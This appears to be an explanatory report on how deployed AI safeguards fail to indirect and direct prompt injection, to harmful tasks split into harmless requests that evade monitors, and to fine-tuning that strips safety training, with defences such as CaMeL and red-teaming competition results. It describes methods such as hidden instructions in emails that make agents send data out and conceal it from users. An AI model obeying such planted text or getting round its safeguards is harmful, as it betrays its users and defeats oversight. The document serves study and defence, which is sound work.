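# Prompt injection, task decomposition and fine-tuning attacks on the safeguards of deployed AI models

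## What safeguards a deployed model has and three ways they fail

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to continue text from a very large amount of writing. Companies deploy these models as chatbots, build them into other software and increasingly run them as agents, which use tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a code editor to carry out a task over several steps. A model that can repair a program can often help to attack one, and an agent that can read somebody's mail may be able to send it to a stranger. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help or taking harmful action. These include the way a company trains the model, the filters around it and account bans.

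This report covers three of the ways attackers can get past these measures. An outsider can plant instructions in a web page or email that the model will read while working for someone else. A user can split a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, then combine the answers. Anyone who can train the model further can weaken its safety training, sometimes unintentionally. A different safeguard fails in each case, so this section describes the safeguards first.

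### The layers around a current model

Safety training is the innermost layer. After a model has learned to continue text, its developer trains it further on examples of wanted behaviour and on ratings of its answers, until it declines requests such as help making a nerve agent. This training makes refusal very likely but does not guarantee it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the developer's published report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards, states that the bare model, with no filters running, responded harmlessly to 94.67% of plainly harmful requests. The rate rose to 99.53% in Anthropic's consumer app, which places written safety instructions before the conversation.

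A deployed model's input mixes text from the developer or operator of the application, from the user, and from third parties whose pages, files and emails the model fetches. In April 2024 OpenAI researchers proposed training models to follow an "instruction hierarchy", which ranks the developer's instructions above the user's and both above third-party text. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) describes this ranking as a learned preference that nothing in the software enforces.

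Classifiers, which sit outside the model, are separate models or probes that flag or block harmful inputs, outputs or actions. Anthropic screens all of Fable 5.1's traffic with a probe that reads the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Traffic that the probe flags as related to cyberattacks goes to a second, slower model, and the results from both determine whether it is blocked. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes a similar safeguard added to the larger GPT-5.6 models. If the activations suggest that a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while another check determines whether to stop or continue it. A separate system scans the messages in every conversation. A fast classifier first picks out those about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and riskier material then gets a closer review.

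On most interfaces, when a request to Fable 5.1 is flagged, the system passes it to an older or weaker model (a "fallback"), usually Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing outright. Classifiers also flag some legitimate requests, and developers choose how many of these false blocks to tolerate. Anthropic chose to block broadly for Fable 5.1, including searches for security holes in compiled programs, though it concedes that some people have innocent reasons to run them.

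Agents need checks on what their tools return and on the actions they take. In many of its products, Anthropic runs probes over tool results, such as the text of a web page, before the model acts on them. Claude Code, its coding agent, now defaults to auto mode, in which a further classifier blocks tool calls that look dangerous. The older method is a permission prompt, where the agent asks the user before doing something risky. OpenAI trains its models to follow a company-wide policy on when to ask, and lets application developers supply their own. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* also recommends that developers add human oversight and content moderation.

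Most of these checks work on one message or one conversation, but account-level monitoring covers many conversations. OpenAI runs automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations, and its staff can restrict or ban accounts afterwards. A monitor that judges a series of requests together is called a stateful monitor. OpenAI justifies relying on this layer by arguing that a would-be maker of biological weapons needs repeated, tailored help, so frequent refusals and bans add up even when one bad answer gets through. Companies also limit who can use the strongest capabilities. Anthropic offers vetted organisations and individuals a version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, called Claude Mythos 5.1. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview*, GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI planned to open the model's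 most advanced cyber functions to a group of testers first.

Fine-tuned models go through additional checks. Fine-tuning trains a model further on a customer's own examples, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Customers can reach a closed-weight model only through the provider's service, so the provider runs the training and can inspect both the data and the resulting model. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes this procedure for several models in the GPT-4 family. Software screens the training data for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and the job fails if it finds too much. After training, the new model is tested in a simulated conversation and cannot be deployed if it scores badly. OpenAI tests a tuned model in 13 categories, each with its own pass mark, according to its *Supervised fine-tuning*. OpenAI is closing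 its fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting organisations new to fine-tuning in May 2026, and existing customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027.

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. The copy retains the model's safety training but not the provider's classifiers, account monitoring or checks on training data. Whoever runs the copy decides whether to replace those missing safeguards.

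### Instructions planted in what the model reads

Anthropic uses the example of an assistant that summarises a user's inbox. The application puts the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the new emails into a single input. One email contains a hidden instruction to send the last month of internal messages to an outside address. If the model treats this instruction as part of its task, it uses its email tool to send the messages. The sender doesn't need access to the user's account, and doesn't need to pick a particular victim because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes.

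In indirect prompt injection, a third party places instructions in content that the model reads while working for someone else. Staff of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), writing in its *Technical Blog*, call this agent hijacking when it makes an agent take unintended, harmful actions. The harm need not involve an action, though. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) listed slanted summaries, suppressed sources and links to fraudulent sites alongside data theft. They also pointed out that an assistant able to both read and send email could spread the planted text like a computer worm.

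Safety training does little against the inbox attack, because forwarding mail is a normal task for a mail assistant and the user means no harm. Filters for dangerous topics find nothing to block, and banning the user would punish the victim. The defence relies first on ranking instructions, which is hard to enforce when all the text arrives in one stream, and then on the probes, the action classifier and the permission prompt. It also depends on what the agent can reach. Rijo recounts that the independent researcher Simon Willison named the worst combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025: private data, exposure to untrusted content and a route for sending information out.

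In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who tries to override the developer's or operator's instructions. People often confuse this with jailbreaking, in which a user's input gets help that the developer trained the model to refuse. Willison (2024) objected to the confusion, and maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* records his two definitions. Prompt injection attacks an application and is possible only if trusted and untrusted text have been joined, while jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into the model. For example, a user who talks a customer-service bot into revealing its operator's instructions has carried out a prompt injection, though the bot may have produced nothing dangerous, and a chatbot with no operator instructions can still be jailbroken.

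Some jailbreaks work on a single request, while a universal jailbreak works across many different ones. OpenAI concentrates on blocking universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity because a serious attack takes dozens to hundreds of turns. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, extends the term to changes to a model's weights. Using "jailbreak" only for attacks through inputs avoids confusing it with fine-tuning.

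### Harmful tasks in harmless pieces

A decomposition attack splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, then combines the answers. The attacker is the user, who controls the wording and order of the requests and, most importantly, what they leave out. Testers hired by Anthropic used this method on Fable 5.1. Each request they sent was defensive or educational on its own, and none revealed the target or the overall aim. The safeguards blocked the requests that did state the aim.

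Reports often call task decomposition attacks "multi-step", but they also use that label for escalation within one conversation, where the user begins innocently and pushes a little further with each message. Anthropic tests for escalation with simulated users who steer towards a harmful end. Its reviewers found that the model behind Fable 5.1 sometimes helped before the user's purpose was clear, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. Better training might correct both errors of judgement, since the model had the whole conversation to go on. When an attacker splits a task into separate requests, that context is missing. Each request may be fine to answer on its own, so a classifier that scores requests one at a time can score every one correctly and still miss the attack. A stateful monitor has a better chance of catching it, but only if the requests come from accounts it can connect.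 If the attacker takes some of them to another company's model, or to an open-weight model at home, no provider sees them all.

### Further training that undoes safety training

A fine-tuning attack is further training of a model that weakens or removes its safeguards. The attacker may be a customer, who controls only the training examples, or someone who has downloaded an open-weight model and controls the whole process. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three situations that call for different defences. In the first, a hostile customer uploads openly harmful examples, which screening can catch. In the second, the hostile customer's examples contain nothing visibly harmful, so screening tends to pass them. In the third, an honest customer training on ordinary data may weaken the safeguards by accident, though to a lesser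 degree.

That last case has no attacker, and it could harm the customer's own users. Qi and colleagues imagine a tutoring chatbot for high-school students whose builder trusts the original model's safety training and never checks whether it survived. The safeguards of the time governed how a finished model responds to prompts. They were designed for a model that stays fixed, but fine-tuning changes the model itself. In the same experiments, the tuned models complied with kinds of request that the training examples had never included. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, took this to suggest that fine-tuning had removed a general restraint rather than taught particular bad behaviours.

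| Attack | Who attacks | What the attacker controls | Who suffers | What misses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | A third party | Content the model will read | The user, or the user's organisation | Safety training, topic filters and account bans, all aimed at a hostile user |
| Decomposition attack | The user | The wording, order and destination of each request | People outside the conversation | Safety training and classifiers that judge each request alone |
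| Fine-tuning attack | A customer, or anyone with open weights | Training examples, or the whole model | People outside, or the customer's own users | Safety training, which the attack erodes; data screening, if the examples look harmless |

### Where the names come from

By Rijo's account, the company Preamble privately reported the first of these weaknesses to OpenAI in May 2022 as "command injection". It became public that September, when Riley Goodside posted examples in which text submitted for translation overrode the instruction to translate it. A day later, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He named it after SQL injection, an old attack in which a website pastes a visitor's input into a database command, letting the visitor rewrite the command. Within the week a recruitment startup had released a Twitter bot built on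 GPT-3, and users got it to post a threat against the president. These were all direct injections. Greshake and colleagues described indirect injection in February 2023 and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and other systems. The first fine-tuning results followed in October. Qi and colleagues removed most of the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. *Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar weakness in eight open-weight models from five organisations.

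### Counting successes

The usual measure of all these attacks is the attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeds at least once in a given number of attempts. A scenario pairs one task for the model with one goal for the attacker. The two rates can differ enormously. In one of Anthropic's injection tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios and succeeded twice, in different scenarios. It therefore succeeded in 0.07% of its 2,800 attempts but in 14% of the scenarios.

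If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The term (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k attempts fail. If p is 1%, an attacker has about a 14% chance of at least one success after 15 attempts and about 87% after 200. The chance is the same if the attacker spreads the attempts across victims, such as by sending the same email once to each of 200 inboxes.

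Treating repeated attempts as independent is a strong assumption. CAISI repeated five injection tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% over all 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly succeed, and even a 10% chance would give a 93% success rate. Some attacks must therefore have failed almost every time while others succeeded right away. When success rates vary this much between scenarios, applying a formula that assumes independence to the average rate overstates how many attacks will eventually succeed. Anthropic also notes that repetition raises the chance of detection.

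A success rate also depends on how the attacks were chosen. A static test uses a fixed set of known attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker adjusts to the model's responses. The attacker is often a red team, a group of people or models that attack a system to find its weaknesses. CAISI ran both kinds of test on an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had resisted hijacking better than most models of its day. Attacks a red team had developed for that model succeeded far more often than the standard set.

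## Theoretical reasons the three failures are hard to prevent

When developers patch known attacks, those attacks succeed less often. But for each of the three failures, researchers have argued that some weakness will remain however many attacks developers patch. The argument about prompt injection is based on how language models process text, the one about decomposition on a mathematical proof, and the one about fine-tuning mainly on measurements of two small models. The three arguments don't deserve equal confidence, and none of them shows how often attacks succeed in ordinary use.

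### One sequence for instructions and data

A language model reads its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email are all part of that sequence. An application can put labels around the email, but the labels are tokens too, and the model can still act on the text between them. Poireault (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, made this argument at a security conference in June 2026 and called the problem unresolved.

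SQL injection, the database attack that prompt injection is named after, resembles it but can be prevented with parameterised queries. The programmer sends the database a command with a gap in it and supplies the website visitor's text separately. The database fixes what the command does before the text fills the gap, so the text cannot become an instruction, whatever it contains.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, technical director David C warns against expecting a cure like the one for SQL injection. A database engine carries out instructions but only stores or looks up data, so software can keep the two apart. A language model only predicts the next token and has no such separation. He gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate has hidden a line telling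 the system to approve the application. Developers can train the model to ignore such lines, mark the CV as data or scan it for suspicious phrases, but he considers all of these attempts to impose a distinction that the technology doesn't have. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program with special privileges that a less privileged party tricks into using them on its behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". Designers should therefore assume that an attacker who can get text in front of an agent can use any tool the agent has. He recommends that a model reading someone's text have no more privileges than that person. An assistant would then lose access to sensitive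 tools while reading email from strangers. He suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. He fears a repeat of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, when many websites already used databases and few of their owners had dealt with the risk.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

The NCSC advises putting limits on the agent that don't depend on a model's judgement. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is one of the first large attempts to do so. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) welcomed it because most earlier proposals had added more AI to detect attacks. In security, a detector that catches 99% of attacks is a failure, because an attacker will look for the 1% it misses.

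CaMeL divides the work between two models, following a design that Willison proposed in 2023. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting. A "privileged" model sees this request but never the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, calls a "quarantined" model to extract the address, and sends the reminder there. The quarantined model reads the email but has no tools. An instruction hidden in the email cannot add a step, because the privileged model wrote the program before the quarantined model read the email.

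The hidden instruction could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, a flaw the CaMeL team pointed out in Willison's original design. Their remedy uses the interpreter, the conventional software that runs the program. It tags every value with its source and who may read it, and anything computed from that value inherits the tag. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes these policies as small functions that take the requested call, its arguments and their tags, then allow or deny the call. In the example, a policy might let the reminder go to a known contact and ask the user about any other address.

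Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, define the central guarantee as control-flow integrity, which means that the choice and order of tool calls must stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data may determine which branch of the plan the agent follows, but it cannot create a new branch. This holds however persuasive the planted text is, an assurance that no amount of training can provide. The guarantee doesn't cover the truth of what the agent reports, so if the user asks for a summary of an email, the email can still distort the summary.

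The usual test for such defences is AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attackers' goals in simulated workplaces, banks and travel services. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe the attack success rate on this test as near zero with CaMeL, and usefulness as still high. Peters-Gill and colleagues rebuilt the test so that several agents share each task, and gave every agent its own copy of CaMeL. This reduced the average attack success rate across five models from 12.9% to 0.2%, and the rate for GPT-4.1, the most vulnerable, from 36.1% to 0.5%.

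All the attacks that still worked exploited the messages between agents. In a separate demonstration, a user asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of some job applicants. The applicant database contained a planted instruction. Neither the database agent nor the coordinator changed its plan, but the coordinator pasted the summary into its message to a third agent, which treated incoming messages as its user's request. That agent's planner treated the planted text as trusted and added a step that emailed the data to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that if agents can pass on what their tools return, any hierarchy of two or more individually protected agents loses the guarantee once one tool returns untrusted data. Their fix sends data between agents through a separate channel that the planner cannot read, and it stopped every attack in the test.

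CaMeL also makes agents less useful. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, the same researchers found that protecting each agent with CaMeL cut the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures occurred because the planner had to fix its plan before seeing any data. If an invoice refers to a second document, for example, CaMeL can fetch that document only if the plan already allowed for it.

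AgentDojo largely hides this drawback, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks that all require this. With CaMeL, no attack succeeded, but none of the four models in their main comparison completed any of the tasks. GPT-4o without a defence completed 53% of them, though attacks succeeded in 38% of test cases. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports less extreme results for CaMeL on newly generated cases, with 2.5% attack success and 27.5% usefulness. A filter that uses a language model to find and remove planted instructions let through 7.5% of attacks but kept usefulness at 90%. Many organisations would probably choose the filter, although it offers no guarantee.

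Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies. Willison worries that users who face constant requests for approval will start saying yes to everything. Fogel described attacks in which a list of pre-approved commands helped the attacker because it already contained the commands the attack needed. The code can also fall short of the design. CaMeL's interpreter can miss a dependency when untrusted data decides whether the program assigns a value at all, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that building on Python makes it harder to give strong guarantees about information flow.

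The single-sequence argument is therefore a good reason not to expect a guarantee against prompt injection from the model itself. A system around the model can offer one if its owner accepts a less flexible agent. The argument also gives no estimate of how often attacks succeed. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in the multi-agent test without CaMeL, though Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger, adaptive attacks might have succeeded. Adapting an attack may help less against defences outside the model. In a small test in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), one such defence let through 4.2% of fixed attacks and 2.6% of adaptive ones.

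### Harm that lies only in the combination

CaMeL can trace data because everything passes through one interpreter, but in a decomposition attack the crucial step is combining the answers, which the attacker does on their own computer. For example, a harmful program might need three functions that honest programmers also ask for. To stop the attack, the provider needs to know whether the same person is collecting all three.

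*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) works out how well the best possible monitor could do without information about who will pool the answers. This hypothetical monitor has unlimited computing power and access to all past and present requests, along with the accounts, timing and routing behind them. It can also identify exactly which capability each answer would supply. The attacker, however, can open new accounts that the service cannot connect to old ones.

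Suppose three accounts each ask for one of the three functions. The accounts may belong to one attacker or to three strangers, but the service's records are identical in both cases. A monitor therefore can't distinguish them, and a block that stops the attacker would also stop a stranger. Checking the model's draft answers or internal activations doesn't help, because the service computes these from the same requests. A better classifier can identify more accurately what a request supplies, but it still can't determine where the answer goes.

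How much protection is possible then depends on how well the monitor can link an attacker's requests. If it can link them all, it can track which pieces the attacker has and refuse the last one. If it could identify everyone who pooled answers, it would stop every attack without blocking anybody else. When the attacker uses fresh accounts, the monitor can still give some protection by treating new accounts more strictly, provided that honest users who want the same functions keep returning through accounts the service recognises. In the dataset Sun and colleagues built, this stopped every attack limited to one attempt while blocking about 0.8% of the legitimate requests for those functions.

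The difficult case is the one where honest users also arrive through fresh accounts. For an attacker who gets one try at each piece, the lowest attack success rate that any monitor can achieve is

1 − B/D

or zero if B is larger than D. Here B is the number of legitimate requests for the same pieces that the monitor expects to block, and D is the number it would have to block to stop every harmful task. To spoil a task, the monitor needs to withhold only one of its pieces, so it picks the one that the fewest honest users want. D is the sum of those smallest numbers over all the tasks. Every gain in security has a fixed price in false blocks.

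The dataset contained 91 harmful programming tasks and 11,393 legitimate requests for the pieces those tasks break into. Stopping every attack would mean blocking 1,998 of the legitimate requests (D), or 17.5%. If a provider blocked no more than 1% of them, about 94% of attacks would still succeed. The real monitors that Sun and colleagues tested did worse than the ideal one.

Retrying helps the attacker further. If the tries are independent, the chance of obtaining each piece grows as it does for repeated prompt injections, and the chance of completing the task is the product of the chances for all the pieces. If each of three pieces gets through 20% of the time, one try at each completes the task in 0.8% of cases, and ten tries at each complete it in 71%. The attacker also learns from every block which wording or account works better, while the monitor gets no feedback on whether it blocked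 the right person. Even in the favourable case where honest users are recognisable, the calculated attack success rate rose from zero after one attempt to 37% after two and 92% after sixteen.

### Few attackers among many users

Even a monitor with good evidence about each user can block far more legitimate users than attackers when attackers are rare. Suppose a hypothetical service has a million legitimate users and ten attackers, and its monitor detects 90% of attackers and wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate users. It blocks nine attackers and 1,000 legitimate users, so fewer than 1% of the users it blocks are attackers. To block only as many legitimate users as attackers, it would need a false-block rate of 0.0009%, more than a hundred times lower.

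If the 0.1% false-block rate applies to each request rather than each user, and each legitimate user sends 100 requests, about 9.5% of them, or some 95,000 people, will be wrongly blocked at least once, assuming the errors are independent. Sun and colleagues point to the same lesson from the older field of intrusion detection, where the usefulness of an alarm depends heavily on how rare intrusions are.

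These figures are less alarming if the consequence of being flagged is mild. A provider could have staff review 1,009 accounts, or pass the flagged requests to a weaker model. Automatic bans would be much harder to justify at the same error rate.

The proof about pooled answers assumes that fresh accounts are available and that the service has no independent evidence linking them. It therefore does not cover identity checks, payment records, reputation, limits on new accounts, or restricting a capability to approved users. These measures reduce privacy and access, and attackers may find ways around them, but they can change the proof's result, which a better text classifier cannot.

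The 17.5% figure applies only to legitimate requests for the same pieces. If these made up 1% of a service's legitimate traffic, and the monitor blocked nothing else, stopping every single-attempt attack would block less than 0.2% of legitimate requests overall. The real share is currently unknown. Public records of conversations don't show which accounts belong together or who combines answers elsewhere, so Sun and colleagues had to construct their traffic, and their tasks were synthetic programming problems. The result establishes a limit on what such a monitor can determine, but doesn't measure how many people carry out these attacks.

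### Safety training that changes the first few words

Safety training adjusts a model's weights, and later training can adjust them again, including those responsible for refusals. This explains why fine-tuning attacks are possible, but not why they need so little training. In 2023, fine-tuning on ten examples removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards.

Several of the same researchers later offered an explanation for that result. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. When they sent 330 harmful requests to the seven-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama-2, 96.1% of its replies opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Even a base model, which has learned only to continue text and has had no safety training, will usually continue a refusal once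 one has started. When they forced the base version of Llama-2 to begin its replies with "I cannot", harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 16.4%, and a slightly longer apology reduced them to 2.1%.

They also compared the two versions token by token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. At each position in a reply it is

D = Σ P(v) log [P(v) / Q(v)]

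where P(v) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to v as the next token, Q(v) is the base model's probability, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. D is zero when the models agree completely. On harmful answers it was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, and the chat version of Google's Gemma showed the same pattern.

The probability of a whole harmful reply is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. If training pushes the first factor to nearly zero, the product is nearly zero even when the second factor remains close to one. The model can then look safe while having little protection if something gets it past the opening. When the researchers supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful replies from the safety-trained models rose from near zero to more than half.

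Ordinary training methods give a model little reason to learn anything deeper than refusing at the start of a reply. People who write example refusals for training don't start with a paragraph of dangerous advice and then stop. Training on ratings has a similar gap, because the model is rated only on replies it produces. Once it always refuses immediately, it is hardly ever penalised for what it would do after a harmful start.

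Fine-tuning on harmful examples produces the largest errors, and so the largest corrections, in the first few tokens of an answer. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 this way, its share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates to the weights. To test their explanation, they repeated the attack with a training objective that penalised changes to the first five tokens. The share of harmful answers reached 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary training, which is fairly strong evidence that the opening tokens matter.

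This doesn't show that the opening words of a reply fully explain the failures. The same researchers also trained Llama-2 to return to a refusal after a harmful beginning. Supplying that beginning then worked less than 5% of the time, but fine-tuning on harmful data still broke its safeguards. One of the researchers, Prateek Mittal, says in Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deeper training is necessary but not sufficient. "Shallow" may also describe a model's replies better than its internal workings. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), a probe can detect harm more clearly as a harmful reply gets longer, if it reads the model's activations at an inserted marker like the one that normally opens the assistant's turn. Developers may be able to use that signal to stop a reply midway.

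Safety training does not have to be shallow. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats shallowness as the norm for current models, but describes a design in which the model assesses the request before recording a decision. This spreads the effect of training across the assessment instead of concentrating it in the opening words of a refusal.

Only the party that runs the training can apply such findings. With a closed-weight model, the provider chooses the training objective and can protect the opening tokens without the customer's cooperation. With an open-weight model, whoever downloads it chooses the objective, and an attacker will leave the protection out, so the developer has to build in any resistance before publishing the weights. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a further risk for honest users of downloaded models.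 An attacker can publish an adapter, a small file of additional weights, that adds hidden behaviour to the models of people who install it.

The main measurements come from two models with about seven billion parameters each, and even these behaved differently. Harmless training on summaries of conversations raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4% in Llama-2, but only from 1.8% to 2.0% in Gemma. Li and colleagues also found that the strength of attacks varied from model to model and did not rise steadily with size. The fact that weights can change doesn't prove that safeguards are always easy to remove, or that every customer's training will damage them. The danger also depends on the model's abilities, since removing refusals doesn't give the model knowledge it lacks.

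## Experiments and a public competition on prompt injection

Researchers first measured how often prompt injection works by planting instructions in simulated workplaces and counting how often an agent followed them. Later tests let attackers adapt to the model, and far more attacks succeeded. The most detailed public results come from a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. These rates depend heavily on what the attackers could see and what counted as a success.

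### AgentDojo and fixed attacks

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test that researchers later used to measure CaMeL. Its four simulated settings are an office suite, a team chat service, a travel agency and a bank. The first version had 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing each task with every goal in the same setting gave 629 test cases. Later versions have more goals and, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), over 900 pairs.

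Each agent gets three scores. Benign utility is the share of users' tasks that it completes without an attack. Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task correctly, with no harmful side effects, despite the planted instruction. The targeted attack success rate is the share of test cases in which it carries out the attacker's goal. An agent that refused to open any email would have a very low attack success rate but also very low benign utility. One defence in the original experiments stopped the agent whenever a classifier flagged a possible injection, but the classifier raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks.

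Conventional code scores the results by checking whether an email went out or money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an instruction that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

In 2024 the more capable models tended to be easier to hijack, probably because weaker models often failed at the attacker's task even when they tried to do it. A low attack success rate could therefore reflect incompetence, which AgentDojo can check for by giving the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request. Attack success also varied widely within a single model. Attacks on GPT-4o worked 92% of the time in the team chat setting, where attackers controlled much of what the tools returned. In the travel setting, no attack achieved a goal that required two unrelated harmful acts.

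The attacks supplied with AgentDojo are generic texts, not written for any particular model. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that, for any specific attack, it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops that attack and little else. They designed AgentDojo so that others could add new attacks, but a researcher who runs only the supplied ones is running a static test. As those texts circulate, developers can train models to resist them, which makes the scores less useful for predicting the effect of a new attack.

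A defence can also score well partly because of the mix of test cases. One simple defence made the agent choose the tools it needed before it read anything untrusted, which cut the attack success rate on GPT-4o to 7.5%. It worked well because many of the users' tasks only required reading, while the attackers' goals required sending or changing something. In 17% of the test cases, the tools for the user's task were also enough for the attack, so this defence could not help.

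### CAISI's hijacking experiments

In January 2025, CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* showed how much a static score can miss. Before testing an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI spent several days fixing bugs in AgentDojo and adding more serious goals for the attacker. The new goals were to run a program from an untrusted address, send out large amounts of the user's data, and email a personalised phishing link to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent frequently followed the planted instructions for all three.

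The staff then worked with red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to develop attacks tailored to this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the office tasks and measured success on tasks they had held back, so an attack could not score well just by fitting the tasks used to develop it. The strongest of AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests that an attacker may not need to know much about the victim's software.

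Both tests used the same model, so a developer who had seen only the 11% figure would have badly underestimated how vulnerable it was. The 81% figure is also limited, because it comes from the best attack that one skilled team found against one model from 2024.

CAISI concluded that evaluators should keep extending the shared tests, adapt their attacks to each new model, and allow for repeated attempts, which raised the success rate in its own experiment. They should also report results for each of the attacker's goals, because an average gives every goal equal weight. The five goals in the experiment ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to copying and deleting the user's largest files and then demanding a ransom. A data theft that rarely succeeds may deserve more attention than a harmless email that nearly always does. Running a malicious program was both likely to succeed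 and severe in its consequences.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reported that adaptive attackers also broke published defences with claimed attack success rates near zero.

### A competition with two conditions for success

A public contest can produce many adaptive attacks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends contests particularly for models that already resist the known static attacks. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a contest in which 839 people submitted 208,095 different attacks on email assistants with various defences. In the contest reported in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), participants made 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models, and more than 60,000 (about 3%) succeeded. The organisers then used the data to build a benchmark on which attacks succeeded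 nearly 100% of the time. The benchmark's rate is higher because it could start from attacks that had worked, whereas the contest's rate includes participants' failed experiments.

The security company Gray Swan, which ran that contest, later held the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena with the UK AI Security Institute and several model developers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues published the results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* in March 2026. The competition lasted three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. Of its 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents with tools for work such as shopping, healthcare or home automation, 15 involved coding agents, and 8 involved agents that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard.

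Each scenario began partway through a conversation. The participant wrote text for one place that an outsider could plausibly control, such as a product review, a code comment or an advertisement. The agent then had one turn, in which it could use several tools. In one scenario, a user asks a shopping assistant to post a five-star review. The attacker writes the text of an earlier review on the same page and tries to make the assistant post a one-star review and tell the user that the five-star review is up. The organisers chose harmful acts close to the agent's normal work, which are harder to recognise than requests unrelated to the task.

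To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent carry out the harmful act and hide it from the user in its final reply. Agents often keep a log of every tool call, but few people read a long one, so most users judge the work by the reply. Someone who learns that an assistant has sent a file to a stranger can at least change passwords and warn colleagues.

Two judges checked these conditions. A program checked for the harmful act by comparing the agent's tool calls or clicks with the target. A language model then scored the visible reply from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria, and the attack passed if every score cleared a threshold of 7. One criterion was always whether the reply concealed the attack, and others included whether the agent gave the user a false explanation. The organisers removed the attacker's text from the transcript before the model judged it, which avoids the danger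 Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out. They based the threshold on experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data.

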